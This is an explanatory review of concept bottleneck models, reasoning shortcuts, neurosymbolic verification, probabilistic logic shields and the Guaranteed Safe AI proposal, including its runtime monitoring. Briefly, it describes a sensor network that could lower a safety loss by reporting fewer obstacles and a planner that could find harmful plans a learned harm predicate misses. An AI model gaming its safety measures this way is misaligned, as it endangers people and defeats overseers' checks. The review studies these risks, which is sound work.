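Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training never creates a bottleneck, because it requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They add a penalty for this extra information, defined as I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that score zⱼ carries about the image x once the true concept cⱼ is known.

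The penalty gives each yes-or-no concept a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. The network computes a value fⱼ(x), and the model adds random noise with a variance of 1 before using it. The penalty for one image and one concept is then

½ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

multiplied by a weight γ. A shopping street and a country road without red lights now have the same target for "red light", so the network loses by giving them different scores. The noise matters because a label function could otherwise read differences of any size, however small.

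The average penalty, before multiplying by γ, is also an upper limit on the surplus information. If the scores typically miss their targets by 0.5, the limit is 0.125 nats, or about 0.18 bits, per concept. With 112 concepts, the combined limit is about 20 bits, well above the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 bird species.

To test the method, the researchers left some image properties out of the model's list of concepts. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed beyond what the true concepts did. The table gives this leakage measure first and label accuracy second, both in percent. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and Shapes3D contains computer-generated 3D scenes. In both, the label is the object's shape.

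| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

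The autoregressive model looks leaky only because the researchers examined its scores before rounding, while its label function receives the rounded values. On the first two datasets, its accuracy is almost the same as the strongly penalised model's, as expected if both methods leave only the named concepts, which carry little information about shape in these datasets.

The leakage measure on Shapes3D covers only the colours of the floor and walls, so it misses leaked information about shape. Under the weak penalty, measured leakage is just 2.5%, but the model still names every shape correctly, while the concepts alone would allow it to do so only about 30% of the time. The scores must therefore contain nearly complete information about the shape.

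The penalty reduces leakage much less on photographs. Even the strongest version barely reduces it on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy falls only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. Interventions work better than in an ordinary CBM, whose error can rise as people correct more concepts. They are also easier to define, because 3 and −3 are natural values for "true" and "false".

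### Concept labels and reconstruction

This kind of penalty requires knowing the true concepts. When a system learns from answers alone, changing the rules, the data, the training objective or the network's architecture can instead reduce the number of shortcuts.

Concept supervision changes the training objective by penalising wrong concepts as well as wrong answers. Marconato and colleagues calculated its effect in their 2023 paper. Let n_y again be the number of concept combinations that lead to label y, and let ν_y be the number of those for which somebody has labelled an example. If the data contain every combination and the network reads the whole input together, then

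number that fit = Π_y n_y^(n_y − ν_y)

They made a similar calculation for reconstruction, in which a second network tries to rebuild the input from the concepts. If two situations produce the same concepts, the second network lacks the information to rebuild the right one. Perfect reconstruction therefore excludes every grounding that merges two combinations, and the count becomes Π_y (n_y − ν_y)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

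For the driving rule, the two formulas give:

| "Stop" combinations with a labelled example | Groundings that fit | With perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction removes most shortcuts, but a guarantee that none remain requires only one fewer label. In the driving dataset BDD-OIA, 280 combinations of concepts lead to "stop". In the worst case, the guarantee would require labelled examples of all 280, or 279 with reconstruction. The number of possible combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept, so 21 concepts allow about 2.1 million, although the rules exclude many of these.

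The 2023 experiment confirmed that reconstruction alone isn't enough. For three-bit XOR, reconstruction reduces the number of groundings that fit from 65,536 to 576, but a DeepProbLog model trained with it still learned a shortcut. The model reconstructed its input perfectly because its code, though wrong, was different for each combination of bits.

Reconstruction also requires the concepts to account for everything in the image except stylistic details, such as handwriting, that vary independently of them. This is plausible for digits but not for a street scene. The 2026 overview calls the method impractical for complex real images, where rebuilding a pedestrian would require separating the person from the background. Reconstruction is also risky with soft concept scores because it rewards the network for packing image detail into them, which is the information that Almudévar and colleagues'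 penalty removes.

Concept supervision has worked better in practice. According to the overview, it prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes. It did not do so on BDD-OIA, where even a network trained directly on the concept labels recognised the concepts poorly.

### More tasks and more rules

Training one perception network on several tasks that use the same concepts can also exclude wrong groundings. This is equivalent to training on a single task that combines all their rules, so a grounding remains possible only if it gives the right answer to every task.

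The two training sums from earlier, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, show how much the choice of tasks matters. For each set of answers, the table gives the number of ways to read the four digits that fit those answers.

| Answers in the training data | Groundings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that sum and product together leave only the correct grounding here. This is wrong, because swapping the readings of 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, and neither does swapping those of 2 and 3. The combination did work in the earlier experiment with the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), because 0 and 1 each appear in two pairs, which fixes the order of the digits.

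The method needs answers for every task and a designer who can think of suitable tasks. It needs no labels for individual concepts.

Designers can sometimes add a constraint to the existing rules instead. If the driving program also has a concept for green lights, they can state that a red and a green light never appear together. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian then violates this constraint when the pedestrian stands near a green light. This helps only if the training data contain such scenes, and it isn't possible for some rules, such as addition, where an extra constraint would change what the rule means.

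### Separate objects and prototypes

Processing objects separately is an architectural change that accounts for DeepProbLog's success at addition. For some rules, Wang and colleagues' bound on concept error applies to this design.

As the odd-or-even task showed, separation doesn't help a network distinguish between digits that the rule treats alike. It also can't stop a network from confusing two properties of the same object, such as colour and shape. In a street scene, separation requires finding the objects first, either with hand-drawn boxes, which few datasets include, or with a detection network, which makes its own mistakes.

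Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed. For each concept, a person supplies a few labelled examples, and the average of the network's embeddings of these examples is the concept's prototype. The network classifies a new input by its distance from the prototypes, and an extra loss term trains it to classify the labelled examples correctly.

According to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept supervision does. The proof assumes that the concepts form separate clusters in the embedding space. Under that assumption, ten labelled images might be enough for the digits. "Pedestrian present" is harder, because the images that share this property may have little else in common. In the overview, prototypes, like concept supervision, succeed on digits and simple shapes but fail on BDD-OIA.

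### When the rules are learned too

These results assume that the rules are given and correct. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether the same repairs prevent joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the learned rules can be wrong as well. They trained CBMs to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, processing the digits separately in every run. They varied the share of concept labels from none to all, and in some runs also trained the rule layer directly on true digits and correct answers.

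They also added three methods that need no extra labels: reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning. Entropy maximisation is the term that DeepProbLog's developers added in 2021 to spread predictions over all concept values. Contrastive learning trains the network to give the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images.

Concept labels improved both the concepts and the rules. The three other methods didn't improve either any further, even in combination, although contrastive learning did stop the network from merging digits. Training the rule layer directly didn't help much, probably because this task has shortcuts even when the rule is correct. The results on computer-generated scenes were similar. On BDD-OIA, a CBM trained without concept labels or any of the other methods reached an F1 of 0.62 for the actions, 0.43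 for the concepts and 0.42 for the rules.

Even with concept labels for every image, a learned rule can use either of two concepts that always occur together in the training data, so the readable layer may show the wrong reason. Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem applies only to tasks with no joint shortcuts, and it doesn't give an efficient way to meet that condition.

### Renaming concepts after training

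People can name learned concepts after training by matching them to labelled examples, but this works only if the network has learned the true concepts under different names, as in the earlier example of exchanged 3s and 7s. If a network outputs 6 for both 5s and 6s, renaming can't separate them, and any name for that symbol will be wrong for one of the two digits.

The odd-or-even task shows how poorly symbols can match digits. If a network uses one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones, the best matching assigns symbols to only two of the ten digits. When every digit is equally common, the average F1 over all ten is then about 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this value for the two systems that used only two symbols.

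Keeping every combination of concepts distinct isn't sufficient either. Suppose the network in the driving example reports "pedestrian only" when both concepts are true and "both" when there is only a pedestrian. No information is lost, but the reported "red light" is now true when exactly one of the two concepts is true. Swapping or negating concept names can't undo this. Of the five shortcuts that survive perfect reconstruction in this example, renaming repairs only the one that exchanges pedestrians and red lights throughout.

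### Flagging doubtful concepts

If removing the shortcuts is impractical, a system can at least indicate which concepts they affect. For example, a driving system that can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights should assign low confidence to those two concepts and high confidence to green lights. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to assign very high confidence to all three.

Part of the reason is that most of these systems predict each concept independently, given the image. Take two-bit XOR, where flipping both bits never changes the answer. The input is (1,0), so the label is 1. The label can't show whether the network should read the input as (1,0) or as (0,1), and an honest prediction would give each reading a probability of 0.5. But a network that treats the bits as independent can only give each bit a probability of 0.5 separately:

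| Combination | Fits the label? | Independent bits | Honest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0,1) | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | no | 0.25 | 0 |

The independent network assigns probability 0.25 to each of the two combinations that the label rules out, so its probability for the correct label is 0.5 and its loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the probability of the correct label is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This equals 1 only if one of the two is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Training therefore pushes the network toward assigning probability 1 to one reading, even though the data give no reason to prefer either. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the independence assumption prevents networks from representing this kind of uncertainty under most rules.

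One solution is to average the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble. Marconato and other researchers introduced an ensemble method called bears in 2024. Each network still treats the concepts as independent, but an extra loss term encourages the networks to learn different groundings. If one network predicts (1,0) for an input and another predicts (0,1), averaging their probabilities for whole combinations produces the last column of the table. Where the labels determine a concept, all the networks must give it the same value, so the average stays confident. The overview reports that five to ten networks are enough in practice and that bears represents uncertainty better than other Bayesian methods.

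Van Krieken and colleagues' neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one network. The network starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, each based on what it has already revealed. For XOR, it can choose the first bit at random and then set the second to the opposite value. It treats concepts revealed in the same step as independent, so existing methods for computing with rules still apply, but the full sequence of steps can represent dependence between concepts. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive predictor uses the same principle. According to the overview, diffusion models match or improve on bears in how well their confidence reflects their accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

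Neither method identifies what is in the image. A probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" could still make an ambulance slow down, which is better than a confident mistake. But this warning depends on finding more than one grounding, and networks that all learn the same shortcut will predict the same concepts. The method is also less useful when the rules are learned. On the odd-or-even task, adding Bortolotti and colleagues' version of the bears ensemble raised concept F1 from 0.07 to 0.30 but lowered rule F1 from 0.50 to 0.36.

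### The cost of labels

The repairs for leakage assume that every training example already has concept labels, as in an ordinary CBM. The methods for shortcuts differ more in what people have to supply:

| Method | What people supply | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Labelled examples of every combination, in the worst case | Only the correct grounding fits |
| Several tasks | Answers and rules for each task | Fewer groundings fit, and only one if the tasks are well chosen |
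| Separate objects | The location of each object, unless the inputs are already separate | Fewer groundings fit |
| Reconstruction | No labels | No grounding merges two combinations |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples per concept | As good as full supervision if the concepts form separate clusters |
| bears and diffusion models | No labels | No reduction in shortcuts |

Methods that flag uncertainty can reduce the number of concept labels needed for training. In active learning, a person labels only the concepts about which the system is most uncertain. The overview reports that choosing these concepts with bears requires fewer labels than relying on an ordinary neurosymbolic system's confidence, which is often uninformative.

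Foundation models can label concepts for far less money than human annotators, but Debole and colleagues found that the quality varies greatly between datasets. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that wrong labels could pass on a foundation model's biases and even cause joint shortcuts. No repair in this section would catch a consistent labelling mistake. If the foundation model labels red shop signs as red lights, concept supervision, prototypes and the penalty proposed by Almudévar and colleagues will all train the network to do the same. The meaning of "red light" then depends on a second network that nobody can read, and a person still has to check some of the images to find the mistake.

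## What does a readable layer guarantee when perception is opaque?

None of these repairs can ensure that a predicate always means what its name suggests. Whether engineers can still rely on the readable layer depends on which of four guarantees they need:

| Guarantee | DeepProbLog | Network trained with the semantic loss | CBM with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer follows from the predicted concepts | Yes, if the system computes it exactly | Only if a layer computes it from the concepts alone | Yes |
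| The answer obeys the written rules | Yes | No | There are no written rules |
| The concepts are true of the input | No | No | No |
| The explanation gives the real cause | Only from the scores to the answer | Only if a readable layer computes the answer | Only from the scores to the answer |

The CBM in the last column has no unnamed scores. If a model has unnamed scores or a selector like CMR's, the named concepts alone do not determine its answer.

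### From concept scores to an answer

For systems like DeepProbLog, mathematicians can prove that the answer follows from the predicted concepts. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, do so for an algorithm that settles one concept at a time and stops as soon as the others no longer matter. Take the earlier scores of 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0.7 for "red light". If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop and the algorithm can ignore the light. If there is none, the answer depends on the light:

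0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.73

The proof shows that the algorithm always finishes and returns the exact probability of the answer, given the true probabilities of the concepts. In practice, it uses the network's estimates because nobody knows the true probabilities. If the 0.7 came from a red shop sign, the algorithm calculates 0.73 correctly from a wrong input. Valentin and colleagues say that earlier approximate methods for large programs offer no guarantees, while their own approximate version limits the error in the reasoning.

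### Enforced rules and encouraged rules

DeepProbLog applies its rules to every new image, whereas the semantic loss only penalises violations during training. Suppose a network trained with this penalty has separate outputs for "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop", and the rule is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. On a new image, the three outputs are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that they obey the rule is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty would be −log 0.18, or about 1.7. During training, this penalty would push the outputs towards agreement with the rule. In use, the penalty no longer applies, so the car reports a pedestrian but does not stop. DeepProbLog has no separate output for "stop" and would compute a stop probability of 0.9 from the same two concept scores.

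DeepProbLog's guarantee applies to probabilities, so it can appear to fail when concept scores are rounded. If the scores for "pedestrian" and "red light" are both 0.4, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. But a display that rounds the scores to 0 would show no pedestrian and no red light, and the car would seem to have stopped for no reason.

Interventions on the concept scores can explain a decision only in terms of those scores. In the first driving example, setting "red light" to 0 made stopping unlikely, so the high score was the main cause of the decision. But the program can't show what raised the score, and under a reasoning shortcut it may have been a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out that people are likely to overlook this possibility, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol's name and its meaning agree by construction.

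### How errors add up

The design does not guarantee that the concepts are true, so engineers have to estimate how often they are. Suppose a conclusion needs five predicates, each right on 98% of images. The share of images with at least one error is largest, at 5 × 2% = 10%, when no two predicates fail on the same image. All five are therefore right on at least 90% of images, however their errors are related. If the errors are independent, all five are right on 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, of images.

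In general, if each of m predicates is wrong on a share e of the images, all of them are right on at least 1 − me of the images, and on (1 − e)ᵐ if the errors are independent. With e = 2%, this gives:

| Predicates needed | Minimum, whatever the dependence | Independent errors | Errors always on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
| 20 | 60% | 66.8% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% | 98% |

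To bring the minimum for 50 predicates back up to 90%, each would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

A model can get the answer right more often than it gets every concept right. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, the independently trained bird model got 3.4% of its concepts wrong on average. If the errors were independent, all 112 concepts would be right for at most about 2% of the birds, but the model named the right species for 76%. Errors tend to cluster in difficult photographs, and a weighted sum can still give the right answer despite a few of them. A rule that requires 50 facts to be true fails if the model misses any one of them.

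An accuracy of 98% can also hide the errors that matter most. If pedestrians appear in 2% of images, a network that never reports a pedestrian is right 98% of the time, but its miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it fails to report, is 100%. Engineers need to know the miss rate when the network's output feeds a braking rule.

### Test results and new conditions

All of these calculations use rates measured on test data, which are averages over the conditions in that data. Suppose a predicate is right 99.5% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog. If 95% of the test images show clear weather and 5% show fog, its average accuracy is 98%. In a month when half the images show fog, the average falls to about 85%, and the minimum probability that five such predicates are all right falls from 90% to 24%, even though the car still obeys the same rules. Fog is also likely to affect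 several predicates at once, so an estimate that assumes independent errors is unreliable too.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a similar warning about road tests. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. The estimate might no longer hold if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Even under constant conditions, the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one.

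### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, including ones that no test set contains. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by using a second neural network in the statement. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a network that detects stop signs, the property is:

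if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x

They call g a specification network. Their tool translates every neuron of both networks into a mathematical constraint, adds the negation of the desired property, and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. A solution is an image on which g detects a stop sign and f does not slow down. If no solution exists, the property holds for every possible image.

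The networks in their experiments were tiny. For German traffic signs, they shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels. The network they were checking had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of five. They tested whether the first network always classifies an image as a particular sign when the specification network recognises that sign. The tool proved this for all ten signs they tried. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the 30-minute limit.

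Xie and colleagues believe the traffic-sign networks passed because of the low resolution. The networks could also have passed because a specification network that never answers "yes" satisfies the property trivially. The paper doesn't report how accurate the specification networks were, so it doesn't rule this out.

Now suppose that a similar tool has proved that a car brakes whenever a learned detector reports a pedestrian. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians, the car fails to brake for at most 3% of them, because it can fail only where the detector fails. But the 3% comes from test data and may be wrong in fog. The proof also guarantees that the car will brake for statues if the detector mistakes them for people. In DeepProbLog, the rule already makes the car stop whenever its own `pedestrian` predicate is true, so a proof of this property adds nothing to what a reader can see in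 the program.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. Otherwise both networks might miss the same pedestrians, and the proof would still succeed. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks, in which case manufacturers would share one definition of "pedestrian" and any mistakes in it.

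Xie and colleagues also use a learned network, an autoencoder, to exclude unrealistic images. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input and tends to do badly on unfamiliar inputs. When they considered only images that the autoencoder could reproduce well, the counterexamples looked like digits, whereas without this restriction they were often random noise. The restriction makes the counterexamples more useful for finding faults, but the boundary between realistic and unrealistic images then depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

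### Verifying a whole probabilistic system

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify larger networks together with a probabilistic logic program. They ask whether small changes to the pixels can change the program's conclusion. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The program computes the probability that the networks' outputs obey these rules:

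P(rules obeyed) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

To check an image, the method gives every pixel a small range around its actual value, then calculates the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer, and for the final probability. If the lower end of the range for that probability is above 0.5, no change to the pixels within their ranges can make the system break the rules by this measure.

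The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose P(brake) can lie between 0.6 and 0.9, P(accelerate) between 0.1 and 0.4, P(red light) between 0.3 and 0.4, and P(car in front) between 0.1 and 0.2. Combining the worst values gives a lower limit of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. But the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to one, so when P(brake) is 0.6, P(accelerate) is 0.4, and the true minimum is 0.792. An overly wide range can't lead to a false proof, but it can prevent the method from proving something true. Manginas and colleagues accept the wider ranges because exact calculation can require checking every combination of upper and lower limits, and the number of combinations doubles with each concept.

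The method was tested on dashcam images of 240 × 320 pixels, with two six-layer networks that were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change that an ordinary digital image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The method could not verify any image against changes a quarter that size. The networks may still withstand such changes, since the method may just have failed to find a proof. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easier to verify could be verified against much larger changes.

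A system can also pass verification while breaking the rules. Suppose the detector misses a red light and gives both "red light" and "car in front" a probability of 0.01, while the other network gives accelerating a probability of 0.99. The formula gives 0.98, so the system appears to obey the rules. If both networks keep making the same mistakes when the pixels change slightly, the image counts as verified even though the car is driving through a red light.

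### Logic shields

A shield checks a system's actions while the system operates. Shields are common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system's policy gives each possible action a probability, and a traditional shield rejects any action that breaks a logical safety rule. The shield has to treat each action as either safe or unsafe, even when the sensor readings are uncertain.

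Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the rejection with a calculation in ProbLog. Neural networks supply the probabilities of facts such as "obstacle in front", and the program computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then adjusts the policy:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(safe if the system takes this action) / P(safe under the old policy)

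In their example, the sensor network gives an obstacle in front a probability of 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To keep the rest simple, suppose the only other action is braking, which is always safe, and the old policy chooses each action half the time. If there really is an obstacle, the result depends on what the network reports:

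| Reported probability of an obstacle | Computed safety of accelerating | Chance of accelerating | Real chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 49% | 44% |
| No shield | – | 50% | 45% |

The shield makes dangerous actions less likely, but it blocks an action completely only if the program assigns it zero probability of being safe. When the network misses an obstacle, the shield barely reduces the chance of a dangerous action.

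Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. The proof is short because the shielded policy gives more weight to actions with above-average safety, which can't lower the average. But "safety" here means a probability computed by the program. If the network confuses left and right, the shield can steer the car towards a real obstacle without contradicting the theorem.

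They tested the method on three simple games with sensor networks that were more than 99% accurate. During training, the shielded systems broke the safety rules 51.3% less than a system without a shield and 24.5% less than one with a traditional shield. With perfect sensors, the reductions were almost the same, at 50.2% and 25.7%, so most of the remaining violations must have had causes other than sensor errors. One cause was an incomplete safety model. In a racing game, the sensors detected grass beside the track but did not capture the car's momentum, and a traditional shield with perfect sensors caused 18% more violations than no shield at all.

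Planning further ahead helps but quickly becomes slow. In a version of Pacman, increasing the planning distance from one step to three lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the program took 0.66 seconds at three steps and 27 seconds at four.

The method also trains the policy with the semantic loss, here −log P(safe). Because the whole program is differentiable, the same loss could in principle train the sensor network too. That would be risky, since the network could lower the loss by reporting fewer obstacles. In the experiments, the sensor networks had learned to detect hazards beforehand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes the computed safety more cautiously, as a probability "according to the encoded specification".

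### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe, as engineers must do for aircraft and nuclear power plants. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verifier can produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

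A specification that mentions pedestrians or harm has to be linked to physical situations. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where it would cover everything people might want in any context. At level 4, the top of the specification is written in logic, but it uses "(uninterpreted) neural components" to connect human concepts to physical states. These components do the same job as neural predicates and can be wrong in the same ways. At level 5, people have audited every part of the specification.

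Under the proposal, engineers can avoid defining each concept separately. They can specify that a whole vehicle must not hit anyone, even if they can't define correct object detection. The specification then doesn't mention the detector, but a proof must still account for what happens when the detector misses somebody, so the detector's errors become part of the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that world models can be wrong. They write that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same arithmetic as for independent predicates. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. The formula assumes that the limit ε still applies when the model has been right at every earlier step. Without that assumption, the guaranteed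 minimum is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm can agree with human judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. A planner that searches millions of plans for one that a learned "harm" predicate labels harmless may find a harmful plan that the predicate misclassifies. The predicate's error rate on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

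Critics doubt that anyone can build a sufficiently accurate world model. Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (a post from early 2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof based on it remains valid even if the model is vague. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

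A model that allows for a learned detector missing pedestrians must treat every apparently empty road as possibly occupied. If the specification permits no collisions, the only provably safe car may be one that never moves. A specification that permits a small probability of harm avoids this problem. Agustin Martinez Suñe defends the proposal on these grounds in another online discussion, noting that it does not depend on a failure rate of 0%. But somebody must still establish the detector's miss rate and ensure that it remains valid under new conditions.

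In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who is apparently the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds (others call him Zac) says it is "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. He says advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the method is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also asks why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring while it runs. In the proposal, monitoring checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switches to a backup system if they don't. That is a good reason to monitor, but it also means the guarantee depends on those assumptions. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

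Hatfield-Dodds also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. A defender replies that the proposal was less than a year old and that projects funded through ARIA, a British research agency, should serve as tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second reply overlooks opacity. An AI system may predict the world using millions of parameters that nobody can read, and such a model would be little help to people who need to check its assumptions.

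The proposal is more convincing where perception plays no part. Steve Omohundro, another of its authors, gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would compare each request with the list, so no network would have to be trained to recognise dangerous sequences. "On the list" has an exact definition that a simple program can check. The board can still make mistakes, and an attacker might tamper with the machine, but there is no learned predicate that could misclassify the request. This approach doesn't carry over to a perception task such as detecting pedestrians, because nobody can list all the images that contain one.

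### Auditing, changing and testing the parts

Even without a guarantee that its concepts are true, a readable layer has practical advantages over a single network that maps pixels to actions. Engineers can audit the rules before using the system. The driving rule has only four combinations of concepts to check, and a computer can quickly go through the millions that BDD-OIA allows. This check would reveal any combination where the rules give the wrong decision. It would not reveal a missing concept, but someone who knows traffic law could read the list of predicates and notice that it doesn't include stop signs.

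Engineers can also change the rules without retraining the perception network, as DeepProbLog's developers did for two-digit addition. Marconato and colleagues count reusing a trained network in this way among the main promises of neurosymbolic AI. Such reuse depends on correct grounding, as the ambulance example showed.

Once engineers have used the concept scores to trace a mistake to one predicate, they can test that predicate separately. For a false "red light", they can collect images of red signs without traffic lights, measure the predicate's false alarm rate, retrain it on those images, and repeat the test. If one network produces several concepts, they also have to retest the others, because retraining may have changed them.

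Knowing each predicate's error rate helps in deciding which one to improve. If "pedestrian" is wrong on 4% of images and four other predicates are wrong on 0.1% each, all five are right on at least 95.6% of images. Making the other four perfect would raise this minimum only to 96%, while halving the errors for "pedestrian" would raise it to 97.6%.

A program can also combine independent detectors explicitly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light:

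```
pedestrian(I) :- camera_pedestrian(I).
pedestrian(I) :- lidar_pedestrian(I).
```

If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only 0.01% of the time. If fog affects both, the figure could be as high as 1%. Since the two detections are separate facts in the program, engineers can count how often both fail instead of assuming independence. For this they need recordings from foggy days in which someone has marked every pedestrian.
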